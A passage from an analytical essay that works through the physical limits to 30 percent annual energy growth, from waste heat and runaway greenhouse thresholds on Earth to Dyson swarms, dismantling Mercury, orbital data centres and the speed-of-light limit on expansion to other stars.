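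Shulman's million watts per person, or 8,200 terawatts in total, looks feasible only with panels like these. If the cells were 40 percent efficient after all losses, they would add about 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, again the equivalent of doubling carbon dioxide. Generating the same power from nuclear energy would add 16 watts per square metre.

He acknowledges that although nuclear plants could supply a very large amount of energy, the heat they release would limit how many the Earth could hold, and too many would eventually boil the oceans. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours calls waste heat the limit that is "toughest to engineer your way out of". That seems right, because other elements can replace caesium and the sea can supplement the land, but the Earth can lose large amounts of heat only by radiating it into space.

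The main way around the limit is to absorb less sunlight, and Balbi and Lingam consider dimming it as an offset. To cancel 4 watts per square metre, mirrors or reflective particles would have to block 1.7 percent of the light the Earth now absorbs. Blocking all of it would let the economy release 238 watts per square metre, or about 121,000 terawatts, without warming the planet, but nothing would grow outdoors and solar panels on the ground would be useless. Even then, growth could last only 33 years, compared with 18 years without an offset.

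### When the Earth would become uninhabitable

Three degrees of warming would do great damage, but it would not stop an economy of robots. Balbi and Lingam use 6 °C of warming as a level that would harm the biosphere, and 42 °C as the point where the planet would begin to lose its water. Warming of 42 °C would raise the average surface temperature to about 330 kelvins (57 °C). In this state, called a moist greenhouse, large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would split it and the hydrogen would escape to space. Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of around 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from its own fuels.

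At 30 percent annual growth, waste heat would reach about 20 watts per square metre after 24 years and about 170 after 32 years. If the greenhouse effect keeps its present strength, those amounts are enough to reach the same thresholds of 6 °C and 42 °C of warming. These dates are too late because Balbi and Lingam leave out climate feedbacks. With the feedbacks usually assumed for carbon dioxide, 8 watts per square metre would cause 6 °C of warming, and waste heat would reach that level in 20 years.

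Nachtrieb and Smith choose an even higher threshold, the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. They calculate the energy demand that would raise the surface to 373 kelvins as

D = P × ((T₂ / T₀)⁴ − 1)

where P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, T₂ is 373 kelvins and T₀ is the temperature today. The trouble is T₀. They define it as the temperature at which the planet radiates exactly what it absorbs, which makes it the emission temperature of 255 kelvins. But T₂ is a temperature at the surface, where the present average is 288. Their formula therefore counts the 33 degrees that separate the surface from the emitting layer as warming still to come.

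The mistake roughly doubles the limit, from about 220,000 terawatts using 288 kelvins to about 435,000 using 255. Correcting it lowers the paper's coefficient k from 10.0 to 9.3. Boiling would then come after 62 years instead of 67 at a continuous growth rate of 0.15, and after a little over 35 years instead of 38 at 30 percent annual growth.

The greenhouse effect matters more than this correction. Neither version of the formula accounts for water vapour. As the sea warms, more water evaporates, until the air is so opaque to infrared that radiation escapes to space only from its upper layers. The temperature of those layers hardly changes however hot the surface gets, so the escaping radiation levels off. Climate models usually give a maximum of about 280 to 300 watts per square metre. If absorbed sunlight and waste heat together exceeded that maximum, the surface would keep heating until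 the oceans had evaporated, which is called a runaway greenhouse.

The Earth now absorbs 238 watts per square metre, so the margin is about 40 to 60. Waste heat would use up that margin at 21,000 to 32,000 terawatts, which growth of 30 percent a year would reach in 27 or 28 years. That is well before boiling in either version of that calculation, and earlier than the 42 °C threshold would be reached without feedbacks. Evaporating the oceans would take thousands of years at that power, so there would be time to reduce power use. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* rightly treats Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years as an upper bound, because people could not survive anywhere near 373 kelvins.

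*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) estimates a similar timescale, with the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence. The paper argues more broadly that the Industrial Revolution began the final phase of human existence, but that claim rests largely on statistical arguments about how unlikely industrial civilization was. Physical limits alone give no reason to expect extinction, since an economy could stop growing before it reached them.

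### The claim that only 6.5 years remain

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a far shorter time in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They claim that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and they propose treating the heat from AI as a new planetary boundary. They say 0.3 °C remains before global warming reaches 1.5 °C. By their figure, warming the climate system by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, which adds up to 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. At that rate, warming by 0.3 °C takes 6.5 years.

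The imbalance exists mainly because greenhouse gases trap infrared radiation. Waste heat from all human energy use equals only about 3 percent of the imbalance, and waste heat from data centres equals less than 0.01 percent. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the primary driver and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor". Their figure of 6.5 years describes the scenario without AI, so it is a rough estimate of when ordinary global warming will pass 1.5 °C, with or without data centres.

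The paper also suggests that uncontrolled growth of AI could cut the time to 4 or 5 years. For waste heat to do this, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over the whole period, starting now. That is 10 to 20 times the world's total energy use and thousands of times that of data centres. Contrary to the paper, 1.5 °C is not a threshold at which the global ecosystem suddenly collapses. Governments adopted it as a target, and climate scientists expect the damage to increase with each fraction of a degree.

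Their figure for the climate's heat capacity also implies that temperature would lag far behind explosive growth. Under 30 percent growth, almost three-quarters of all waste heat ever released would have been released in the previous five years, and the oceans would still be absorbing most of it. When waste heat reached 4 watts per square metre, after 18 years, the total released would have warmed the planet by only about half a degree. The full 3 °C would arrive some seven years later if growth continued, or over many decades if energy use stayed level. Seven years is probably too long, since fast warming leaves less time for heat to sink into the deep ocean. An economy doubling every 2.6 years could therefore go far past a safe level of waste heat before the planet warmed much.

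### The order of the limits

The table puts the main limits in order, assuming that energy use starts at 20 terawatts and grows by 30 percent a year.

| Limit | Terawatts | Multiple of present use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium and iodine reserves, in Binder's design | 60–70 | 3 | 4–5 |
| Waste heat of 1 watt per square metre | 510 | 26 | 12 |
| Known copper resources, in Binder's design | 1,700 | 85 | 17 |
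| Waste heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide, from fusion or fission | 2,000 | 100 | 18 |
| The same heat, from solar panels | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 300 | 22 |
| Solar panels on all land and sea | 20,000 | 1,000 | 26 |
| Start of a runaway greenhouse | 21,000–32,000 | 1,100–1,600 | 27–28 |
| All intercepted sunlight | 174,000 | 8,700 | 35 |

Shortages of particular elements would come first, but they would probably force design changes without ending growth. Heat is the first limit that switching materials cannot avoid. It would become serious after 12 to 18 years in a nuclear-powered economy and after about 20 years in a solar-powered one. The solar-powered economy would then run out of land within about two more years. Fuel would be the last limit reached, provided that fusion works.

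How much warming to accept and how much land and sea to cover are political choices. A cautious society might stop at 1 watt per square metre, while one that cared little for the climate or wild places could continue for more than twice as long. Energy use on Earth could therefore plausibly grow by 30 percent a year for about 12 to 28 years, with most of the serious constraints falling between 17 and 22 years. After that, energy use could keep growing only if energy-intensive industries moved off the planet.

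## From Earth's limits to the whole output of the Sun

At 30 percent growth a year, energy use would take 31 doublings, or 82 years, to rise from all the sunlight the Earth intercepts to the Sun's whole output. Growth on Earth would stop before it used all that sunlight, so industry in space would have to provide more than 31 doublings. If growth on Earth stopped at 6,000 terawatts, the output of solar panels on all the land, reaching the Sun's whole output would take another 36 doublings, or 95 years.

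All of that growth would have to happen in space, with collectors, factories and radiators that nobody has yet built.

### What a Dyson swarm would consist of

The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in his 1960 *Science* paper "Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation". Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces it to science fiction of the 1930s. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that a rigid shell around the Sun, which is what many people picture, would be unstable and mechanically impossible. A swarm of separate collectors avoids these problems because each one follows its own orbit and supports only itself.

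Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose the best-known design in *Eternity in six hours*. Large, light mirrors would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun and focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Sunlight there delivers 9,000 watts per square metre, nearly seven times as much as at the Earth. A sphere with the radius of that orbit has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres, about 80 million times the Earth's surface.

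Mercury would supply the material. It is about 70 percent metal and 30 percent silicate rock, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of its 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms could become mirrors. Spread over the whole sphere, that mass comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. They call this ample because a mirror could be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiffer struts. The film alone would use 0.1 percent of the planet's mass.

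The first step, adding as much power as the Earth intercepts from the Sun, would take 58 million square kilometres of mirrors if a third of the light were converted. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the mirrors would weigh about 230 billion tonnes, equal to 120 years of the world's present steel production. An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years, so it would have that long to make them, and the next doubling would need twice as many.

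Moving to space relaxes the heat limit but does not remove it. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would have to radiate 9,000 watts from each square metre of its outer surface, so the surface would be at about 630 kelvins (360 °C). At the Earth's distance, the surface would be at 120 °C. Computers and factories that needed to stay near room temperature would require more radiating area, roughly that of a sphere somewhat larger than the orbit of Mars. Dyson suggested that astronomers look for the infrared glow of this waste heat.

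The economy would also have to use nearly all of its power in space. Nachtrieb and Smith describe collectors beaming energy back to planets by laser or microwave, but this could work for only a tiny share of the Sun's output. One billionth of that output is 380,000 terawatts, more than twice the sunlight the Earth intercepts, and all of it would end up as heat on the ground. People on Earth could receive data and a limited quantity of goods from the swarm, while the mines, factories and computers stayed near the collectors.

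### Taking Mercury apart

Removing all of Mercury's material against its gravity takes 1.80 × 10^30 joules, as much energy as the world would use in nearly three billion years at the present rate. All the sunlight that strikes the Earth would take about 330,000 years to supply it, even if all of it went into lifting rock. Covering Mercury with solar panels would be no faster, because Mercury intercepts almost exactly as much sunlight as the Earth does (it is smaller, but closer to the Sun). The Sun as a whole emits 1.80 × 10^30 joules in 79 minutes.

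Armstrong and Sandberg get around this with a feedback loop, in which collectors made from the first material lifted off Mercury power the lifting of more. They make five assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy at Mercury.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the energy goes into throwing material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers. The rest goes into refining it or is lost.
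- Turning the material into collectors and moving them to their orbits takes five years.
- Half of the material is usable.

These figures are enough to work through one round of the loop. A square kilometre of collectors catches 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3, of which 0.3 powers the launchers. Each kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape from Mercury, so the launchers can send up 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. At this rate, a collector takes under three days to power the launch of enough material for another of the same size. Six rounds of multiplication by 670 would be more than enough to surround the Sun, which is why the process takes decades instead of millennia. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that it would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled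 in the last four years.

Expanding from one square kilometre to the full sphere in 31 years is much faster than explosive growth. It requires 55 doublings, each taking less than seven months on average. At 30 percent a year, the same expansion would take 146 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, and they are right about the efficiencies. If the collectors were half as efficient, each round would multiply their area by 335 instead of 670, which would add less than four years. The five-year delay matters more, because doubling it would add more than 20 years.

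### Where the Mercury calculation is weakest

The calculation treats energy as the only scarce input. Launchers, refineries and mining robots would also have to multiply 670-fold in each round, but their cost and the time to build them appear only in the fixed five-year delay. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this with a general assumption that machines can eventually do any task that people can, including building more machines. They cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon as evidence that such machines are possible. The design supports the idea that machines could build more machines in a loop, but it provides little evidence of how fast they could do so.

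The assumption is a large one. Removing half of Mercury in the final four years means lifting more than a trillion tonnes a second, over ten times what the world now extracts in a year. Mercury's entire surface would sink about 3 millimetres a second, carrying the mines and launchers down with it.

Heat is a more definite problem. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blogger who writes as thequantummilkman calculates that if Mercury received the Sun's full output and turned it all into heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate that much power. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvins, and Mercury's iron and rock melt at about 2,000. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core, but their timetable sets no limit on the power Mercury can receive.

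The next table shows how long the lifting would take if the surface had to stay below a given temperature. thequantummilkman generously assumes that half the energy does the lifting and half becomes heat on the planet. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, in which a tenth of the energy does the lifting and the rest heats the planet.

| Highest surface temperature | Years if half the energy lifts material | Years if a tenth does |
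|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 K | 840 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 K | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 K | 53 | 470 |

The true figure is probably between the two columns, because much of the refining could happen in orbit. But launchers that work at 3,000 or 4,000 kelvins seem far-fetched, so dismantling the whole planet would more plausibly take centuries or millennia than 31 years. One more round can make up for a lower efficiency but not for a limit on power, because the limit stops exponential growth and holds the rate of lifting constant just before nearly all the mass has to move.

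thequantummilkman considers several ways around the limit. Storing the heat inside the planet fails, because at full power the whole of Mercury would melt within hours. Another proposal is to boil the planet away by pointing mirrors at it until atoms escape by themselves. The post's 97,000 kelvins would be more than enough for that, but mirrors alone could never reach it, since focused sunlight cannot make anything hotter than the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 kelvins.

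Using less of the planet is much more promising. If the collectors weighed a hundredth as much, 39 grams per square metre, the builders would need only 1 percent of Mercury. Lifting that material would take about 1.7 percent of the energy, and the 840 years in the table would fall to 14. The membrane of the Japanese solar sail IKAROS, launched in 2010, was lighter than that, although IKAROS was not a power station. Asteroids could also help, because they have weak gravity and a lot of surface to radiate heat. Half the mass of the asteroid belt would be enough for a complete swarm of collectors weighing 28 grams per square metre.

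So the Mercury calculation is unreliable as a timetable but useful as a test of what physics allows. If the collectors were light, neither the Sun's power nor the supply of metal would rule out 82 years of growth at 30 percent. Whether industry in space could grow that fast depends on how quickly its machines could copy themselves.

### The handover from Earth to space

A large economy on Earth would be approaching its limits while a small one in space was starting. Even if the space economy grew quickly, it would at first add almost nothing to the total. The formula for constant growth leaves this out because it treats the two as one quantity that expands smoothly from the Earth into space.

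Suppose that space industry produces a millionth of the Earth's output when growth on Earth stops. If space industry grows at 30 percent a year, it takes 53 years to catch up. For most of that time, the combined economy barely grows. After 40 years, space industry still produces only 3.6 percent as much as the Earth and adds about 1 percent a year to total output.

The table repeats the example for faster growth. The third column shows when the combined economy is growing at 30 percent again. To avoid any slowdown, space industry would have to reach a millionth of the Earth's output some years before growth on Earth stopped. The last column shows how many years, assuming the Earth's economy kept growing at 30 percent in the meantime.

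| Growth of space industry per year | Years to equal the Earth's output | Years until total growth returns to 30% | Head start needed to avoid a slowdown (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53 | never quite | no head start is enough |
| 60% | 29 | 29 | 67 |
| 100% | 20 | 19 | 30 |
| 200% | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| 300% | 10 | 8 | 10 |

If space industry starts at a millionth of the size of Earth's and grows no faster, it will stay at a millionth however early it starts. Growth can therefore stay at 30 percent a year while space industry takes over from Earth's only if space industry grows considerably faster than that for a decade or more. At 30 percent a year, the most serious limits on Earth are about 20 years away. If space industry were already at a millionth of Earth's output today, it would have to grow by roughly 140 percent a year to take over by then.

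A millionth of present energy use is 20 megawatts, and satellites may well use that much already. But factories on Earth build all of them, and no industry in space yet makes anything substantial from materials found there, so the kind of growth in the example has not started.

Exports from Earth could help space industry catch up sooner. If Earth sent up equipment equal to 1 percent of its own capacity every year, and space industry also grew by 30 percent a year on its own, it would match Earth after 13 years instead of 53, even if it started from nothing. But for an economy using 6,000 terawatts, 1 percent is 60 terawatts of new capacity a year. At 70 watts per kilogram, the figure for the satellites that SpaceX is now designing, that would weigh about 860 million tonnes. Starship, the company's largest rocket, would have to make nearly 16,000 flights a day with 150 tonnes on each. An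 economy 300 times the size of today's might manage this, though it might be easier to send up a smaller amount of equipment that could copy itself.

A slowdown of one or two decades therefore seems more likely than a smooth transition, unless builders start the space industry long before growth reaches Earth's limits. The slowdown would delay reaching the Sun's limit by about as long as it lasted, or by less if space industry then grew faster than 30 percent.

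### Orbital data centres in 2026

Data centres are the first heavy users of energy that companies have seriously proposed moving into space. They suit space better than most industries because they produce information, which can be sent to Earth by laser or radio. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

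The FCC approved part of the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. This schedule implies that the constellation would grow 58 percent a year from 2035 to 2040. There is no evidence that any Starmind satellite is operating yet.

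SpaceX has published a draft design for the first version, AI1. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) lists a sustained power of 120 kilowatts, a peak of 150 kilowatts and a wingspan of 70 metres, wider than a Boeing 747. Two prototypes are due to fly in early 2027. A million of these satellites would use 0.12 terawatts, which is a little over twice what the world's data centres use now and 0.6 percent of the world's energy use. Reaching the Sun's whole output from there would take more than 51 further doublings.

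Computing capacity in orbit is tiny today. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them. Google has announced its Suncatcher project, and the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025.

The most common objection is cooling. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. Ariel Ekblaw of the company Rendezvous Robotics, quoted in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), compares orbiting servers to "little volcanoes". Judging by AI1's figures, the problem seems manageable at this scale. Its 110-square-metre radiator sheds about 1,400 watts per square metre, counting both faces, which is just enough for the peak load. The solar array has to be over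 five times as large as the radiator. Forethought also finds cooling easier than commonly assumed, at 2 to 5 percent of total cost, although nobody has yet flown such light radiators at the necessary scale.

Launch cost is a bigger obstacle. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, but sending a kilogram to orbit costs about $1,500. If launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram, orbital data centres would match the cost of those on Earth. Starship might reach that price if SpaceX could fly each stage about ten times. By early 2026 the company had reused a booster but had not recovered the upper stage intact.

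Another problem is that technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit as they do on Earth, so the panels and radiators that serve those chips are wasted. Forethought assumes that satellites would lose 9 percent of their computing power a year, and so would need about 40 percent more launches and supporting hardware over their lives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the article, *will we really put data centers in space*, considers even this too favourable to satellites, because owners on Earth can keep running old chips for as long as they are useful, and because the model may not allow enough for propulsion, guidance and other satellite parts.

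Amazon, a competitor, told the FCC that the constellation would take "centuries" to build, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). This is about right for the rockets SpaceX flies now. A million AI1 satellites would weigh roughly 2 million tonnes, and the Falcon 9, which flew about 165 times in 2025, carries at most about 17 tonnes. SpaceX replies in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that Starship will be able to launch millions of tonnes a year. If each satellite lasted five years, just replacing the old ones would take about eight Starship flights a day. SpaceX has warned investors that the plan is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

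Forethought concludes that orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could house much of the new capacity in the 2030s. That forecast assumes no transformative AI, so it probably understates what an automated economy could do.

Starmind is still a weak precedent for a Dyson swarm, because every satellite would come from a factory on Earth. The design is also much too heavy. AI1 weighs about 14 grams for each watt it can use. At that ratio, machines using a third of the Sun's output would weigh more than Mercury, Mars and the Moon combined. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan turns half of Mercury into mirrors, and the other half would provide only 1.3 grams per watt. Collectors closer to the Sun could be smaller and lighter than AI1's, but the computers, factories and radiators might still need more material than the mirrors.

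### Epoch AI's call for engineering studies

Few people have worked through such questions in detail. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay published by the research group Epoch AI in July 2026, argues that more people should. It observes that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It cites Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Such a forecast assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to these technologies.

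The essay recommends choosing one technology and defining it precisely, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. Epoch AI praises the planet-dismantling calculation as striking exploratory engineering, the study of machines that physics permits but nobody can yet build. However, the calculation lacks explicit assumptions about AI. The only public study Epoch AI can think of that includes such assumptions is Damon Binder's work on solar power.

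Epoch AI answers the objection that this kind of forecasting never works with two successful predictions. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked these successes to make its point. Both predictions also concerned whether a machine could work, not how fast an industry could build a billion of them, which is the harder question for a Dyson swarm.

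Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI replies that this isn't necessary, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This argument works well for showing that a project is feasible, but a negative result would be less conclusive because smarter AIs might find a design the study missed. Physical limits, such as the heat Mercury can radiate at a given temperature, would apply to any designer. A useful study of a Dyson swarm could start from those limits, then estimate how light a collector can be and how long a mine, a refinery and a launcher would together take to build a second set.

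## Why expansion to other stars cannot sustain 30 percent growth

An economy that already used the Sun's whole output would have to turn to other stars for more starlight. The Milky Way emits about 4 × 10^37 watts. At 30 percent growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 210 years, less than a century after it matched the Sun's output. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and a ship that left today at the speed of light would have covered only 0.2 percent of that distance in those 210 years.

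The formula for constant growth gives the date when demand would equal a resource, which can be long before anyone could reach that resource. The difference hardly matters inside the solar system, which light crosses in hours, but it is decisive for the galaxy, as Murphy points out about his own extrapolation at 2.3 percent a year. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) applies the same reasoning to matter. No civilization, however greedy, could use up the galaxy's resources in less than 100,000 years, or those of the Virgo cluster of galaxies in less than 60 million.

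### How quickly a frontier can add stars

Suppose that ships leave the Sun in all directions at a constant speed v, and that each star starts supplying power as soon as a ship arrives. After t years the frontier is at a distance vt and encloses a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³. If the density of stars is the same everywhere, the available power P rises with the cube of time, so its growth rate is

(1/P) × dP/dt = 3/t

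Faster ships reach more stars, but the percentage growth rate depends only on how long ago the expansion began, because ship speed and star density both cancel out. The continuous annual rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since the expansion began, which gives 0.27 after 11 years, 0.03 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. Doubling the supply of stars requires a radius 1.26 times as large, so a doubling that starts in year 100 takes 26 years and one that starts in year 1,000 takes 260. Eventually the rate drops to about 2/t, because the galaxy's disc is only one or two thousand light years thick and a wide frontier finds new stars only around its rim.

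Exponential growth would require the frontier to keep accelerating. For the volume to grow at a continuous rate r, the radius X has to grow at r/3, which means that the frontier moves at a speed of rX/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, at a radius of

X = 3c/r

Growth of 30 percent a year is a continuous rate of 0.262 per year. If stars are spread evenly, the number within a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows at a rate of 3/r per year, where r is the radius in light years. This rate falls below 0.262 once the radius exceeds 11.4 light years, so beyond that distance no ship could reach new stars fast enough to sustain 30 percent growth.

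This argument is at least 50 years old. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) traces it to a 1975 paper on population growth by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner. In 2002 Colin McInnes called the limit a "light cage". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reports McInnes's finding that a population growing 1 percent a year would reach the limit after 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light years. With slower ships, it would reach the limit after 7,000 years, at a radius of 15 light years. Even a slow-growing civilization would therefore gain little time from much faster ships.

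### What the nearest stars would add

Nachtrieb and Smith call the same threshold the Asimov limit, after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Their coefficients imply that stars near the Sun emit one Sun's worth of light per 250 cubic light years of space. The table uses that density to show how much longer growth could last once an economy uses all the Sun's output.

| Growth per year | Radius where the frontier reaches light speed (light years) | Starlight within it (Suns) | Years added |
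|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 151 | 58,000 | 554 |
| 15% | 21 | 166 | 37 |
| 30% | 11.4 | 25 | 12 |
| 100% | 4.3 | about 1 | less than 1 |

At 30 percent a year, the nearest stars would extend growth from 117 years to about 129. A faster-growing economy gets less from them because it reaches the limit at a smaller radius and uses up everything within it sooner.

Average density is a crude guide to such a small region, but counting the actual stars gives almost the same answer. About twenty known stars lie within 11.4 light years of the Sun. Most are red dwarfs that together shine less than a tenth as brightly as the Sun. Alpha Centauri, the nearest system, gives off as much light as about two Suns, and Sirius as much as about 25. Including the Sun, the total is 29 Suns, which would be far lower if Sirius were not in range, and is enough for nearly 13 years of growth.

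### Head starts, slower ships and building time

Nachtrieb and Smith's sphere expands only as fast as demand requires. But ships could leave much earlier, so that a reserve of stars was ready when demand reached the Sun's full output. At the extreme, they would leave today. The next table compares the two timings at several speeds, still assuming 30 percent growth and that each star supplies power as soon as ships arrive.

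| Speed of ships | Years added if the frontier only keeps pace with demand | Years added if ships leave today |
|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 12 | 42 |
| Half of light speed | 4 | 34 |
| A tenth | 0 | 14 |
| A hundredth | 0 | 0 |

A head start therefore makes a real difference, and the 12-year limit is not quite as hard as Nachtrieb and Smith suggest. But 42 years is an unachievable upper bound, since it would require light-speed ships now. The 30 percent growth would also end abruptly, because the frontier would by then be 159 light years away and the supply of stars would be growing by only 1.9 percent a year.

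Spacecraft today travel at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so they would take more than 40,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Ships would have to travel at more than a third of the speed of light for expansion to keep pace with 30 percent growth even as far as that star.

Colonies would also take time to build. If they could match Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year timetable for surrounding the Sun with collectors, ships that left today at light speed would add 40 years of growth instead of 42. But if a colony started with a one-gigawatt power plant and grew at 30 percent a year, like the home economy, it would need 154 years to use all the light of a Sun-like star. Even a colony at Alpha Centauri would finish about 158 years from now, when demand would be about 60,000 times the Sun's output. Other stars would then add too little to matter. As in the shift from Earth to space,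 the new industry would have to grow much faster than the old one to prevent a slowdown.

The building time at each stop matters less over longer distances. The physicist S. Jay Olson argues in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) that an ambitious civilization would spread at close to the speed of its ships. That is reasonable between galaxies, where a single trip lasts millions of years and a century-long stop adds little. Among the nearest stars, the stops could easily last longer than the trips.

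### Why a galactic civilization does not extend the timeline

Nachtrieb and Smith give two easily confused figures for growth beyond the Sun. Their coefficient for the light-speed limit is 35.5, which corresponds to 237 years at a continuous growth rate of 0.15. Their coefficient for a galactic civilization is about 50, which corresponds to about 333 years at the same rate. They write that such a civilization would provide "only a few centuries of growth" before the speed of light halted expansion.

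The smaller coefficient applies, because growth at 0.15 must stop at the first limit it meets. After 237 years the frontier would be 20 light years away and already moving at light speed, so the economy could not stay on the exponential curve for the further 96 years needed to reach a coefficient of 50. It would keep adding stars, but at the declining rate of 3/t. Only an economy growing by about 0.1 percent a year or less could reach a coefficient of 50 before light speed stopped it. That coefficient is also too low for a whole galaxy, because it represents about 10^35 watts, less than 0.3 percent of the Milky Way's output. The correct coefficient is 56.

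### After the limit

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argue that a civilization reaching the light cage would more likely slow its growth than collapse. Some writers have inferred a collapse by assuming that all the colonies share one economy. Wright and colleagues think settlements around different stars would behave more or less independently, because messages between them would take years.

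This independence seems especially likely at high growth rates. A question sent to Earth from the edge of the 11.4-light-year sphere would be answered 23 years later, by which time an economy growing 30 percent a year would be 400 times as large. Nobody could run markets or plan investment with such a delay. The combined output of these places probably would not be a meaningful total in the way gross world product is.

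It also means that explosive growth could continue locally after it had ended overall. Each new colony would start small beside an unused star and could grow 30 percent a year for a century or more. As long as expansion kept reaching new stars, some colonies would be growing this fast, while the older and much larger ones would have stopped doing so.

Settling the rest of the galaxy would be very slow by economic standards, though not by astronomical ones. Wright and colleagues consider a deliberately slow case, with ships no faster than today's probes, a maximum range of about 33 light years, one launch every 10,000 years from each settled system and no technical progress. The civilization spreads mostly because settled stars drift through the galaxy and pass new ones. It fills the galaxy within 100 million to a billion years. At the faster end of that range, the number of settled stars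 doubles every 2.7 million years on average. Even if the frontier moved at light speed, each doubling would take a few thousand years.

### The reachable universe

Other galaxies contain far more energy, but most of them are permanently out of reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal sent today can never reach a sufficiently distant galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calls the region that such a signal could eventually reach the affectable universe. This region extends to galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

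Ord puts the total power of the affectable universe at 4 × 10^46 watts, a billion times that of the Milky Way. Power use growing 30 percent a year would reach that level in 292 years if distance didn't matter. But travellers at light speed would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies and about 100 billion to reach 99 percent. Over the first 30 billion years, the number of galaxies reached would grow by an average of less than a ten-millionth of a percent a year.

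If ships keep up a constant fraction of light speed, the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of that fraction, so ships at a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as ships at light speed. Keeping up the speed is difficult because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do coast, which partly explains their lower estimates of about 4 billion galaxies at 99 percent of light speed and 116 million at half of light speed. *Eternity in six hours* estimates that launching the probes would take about six hours of the Sun's output, so energy would not be the obstacle.

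A civilization also could not pool everything it found. Ships that travelled more than half the radius of the affectable universe could never return or send a signal home, so only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for two-way contact. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) similarly finds that the home galaxy could never observe some of its own colonies. Competition from other civilizations might limit expansion further. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) calculates that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilization would mean that humanity had less room to expand.

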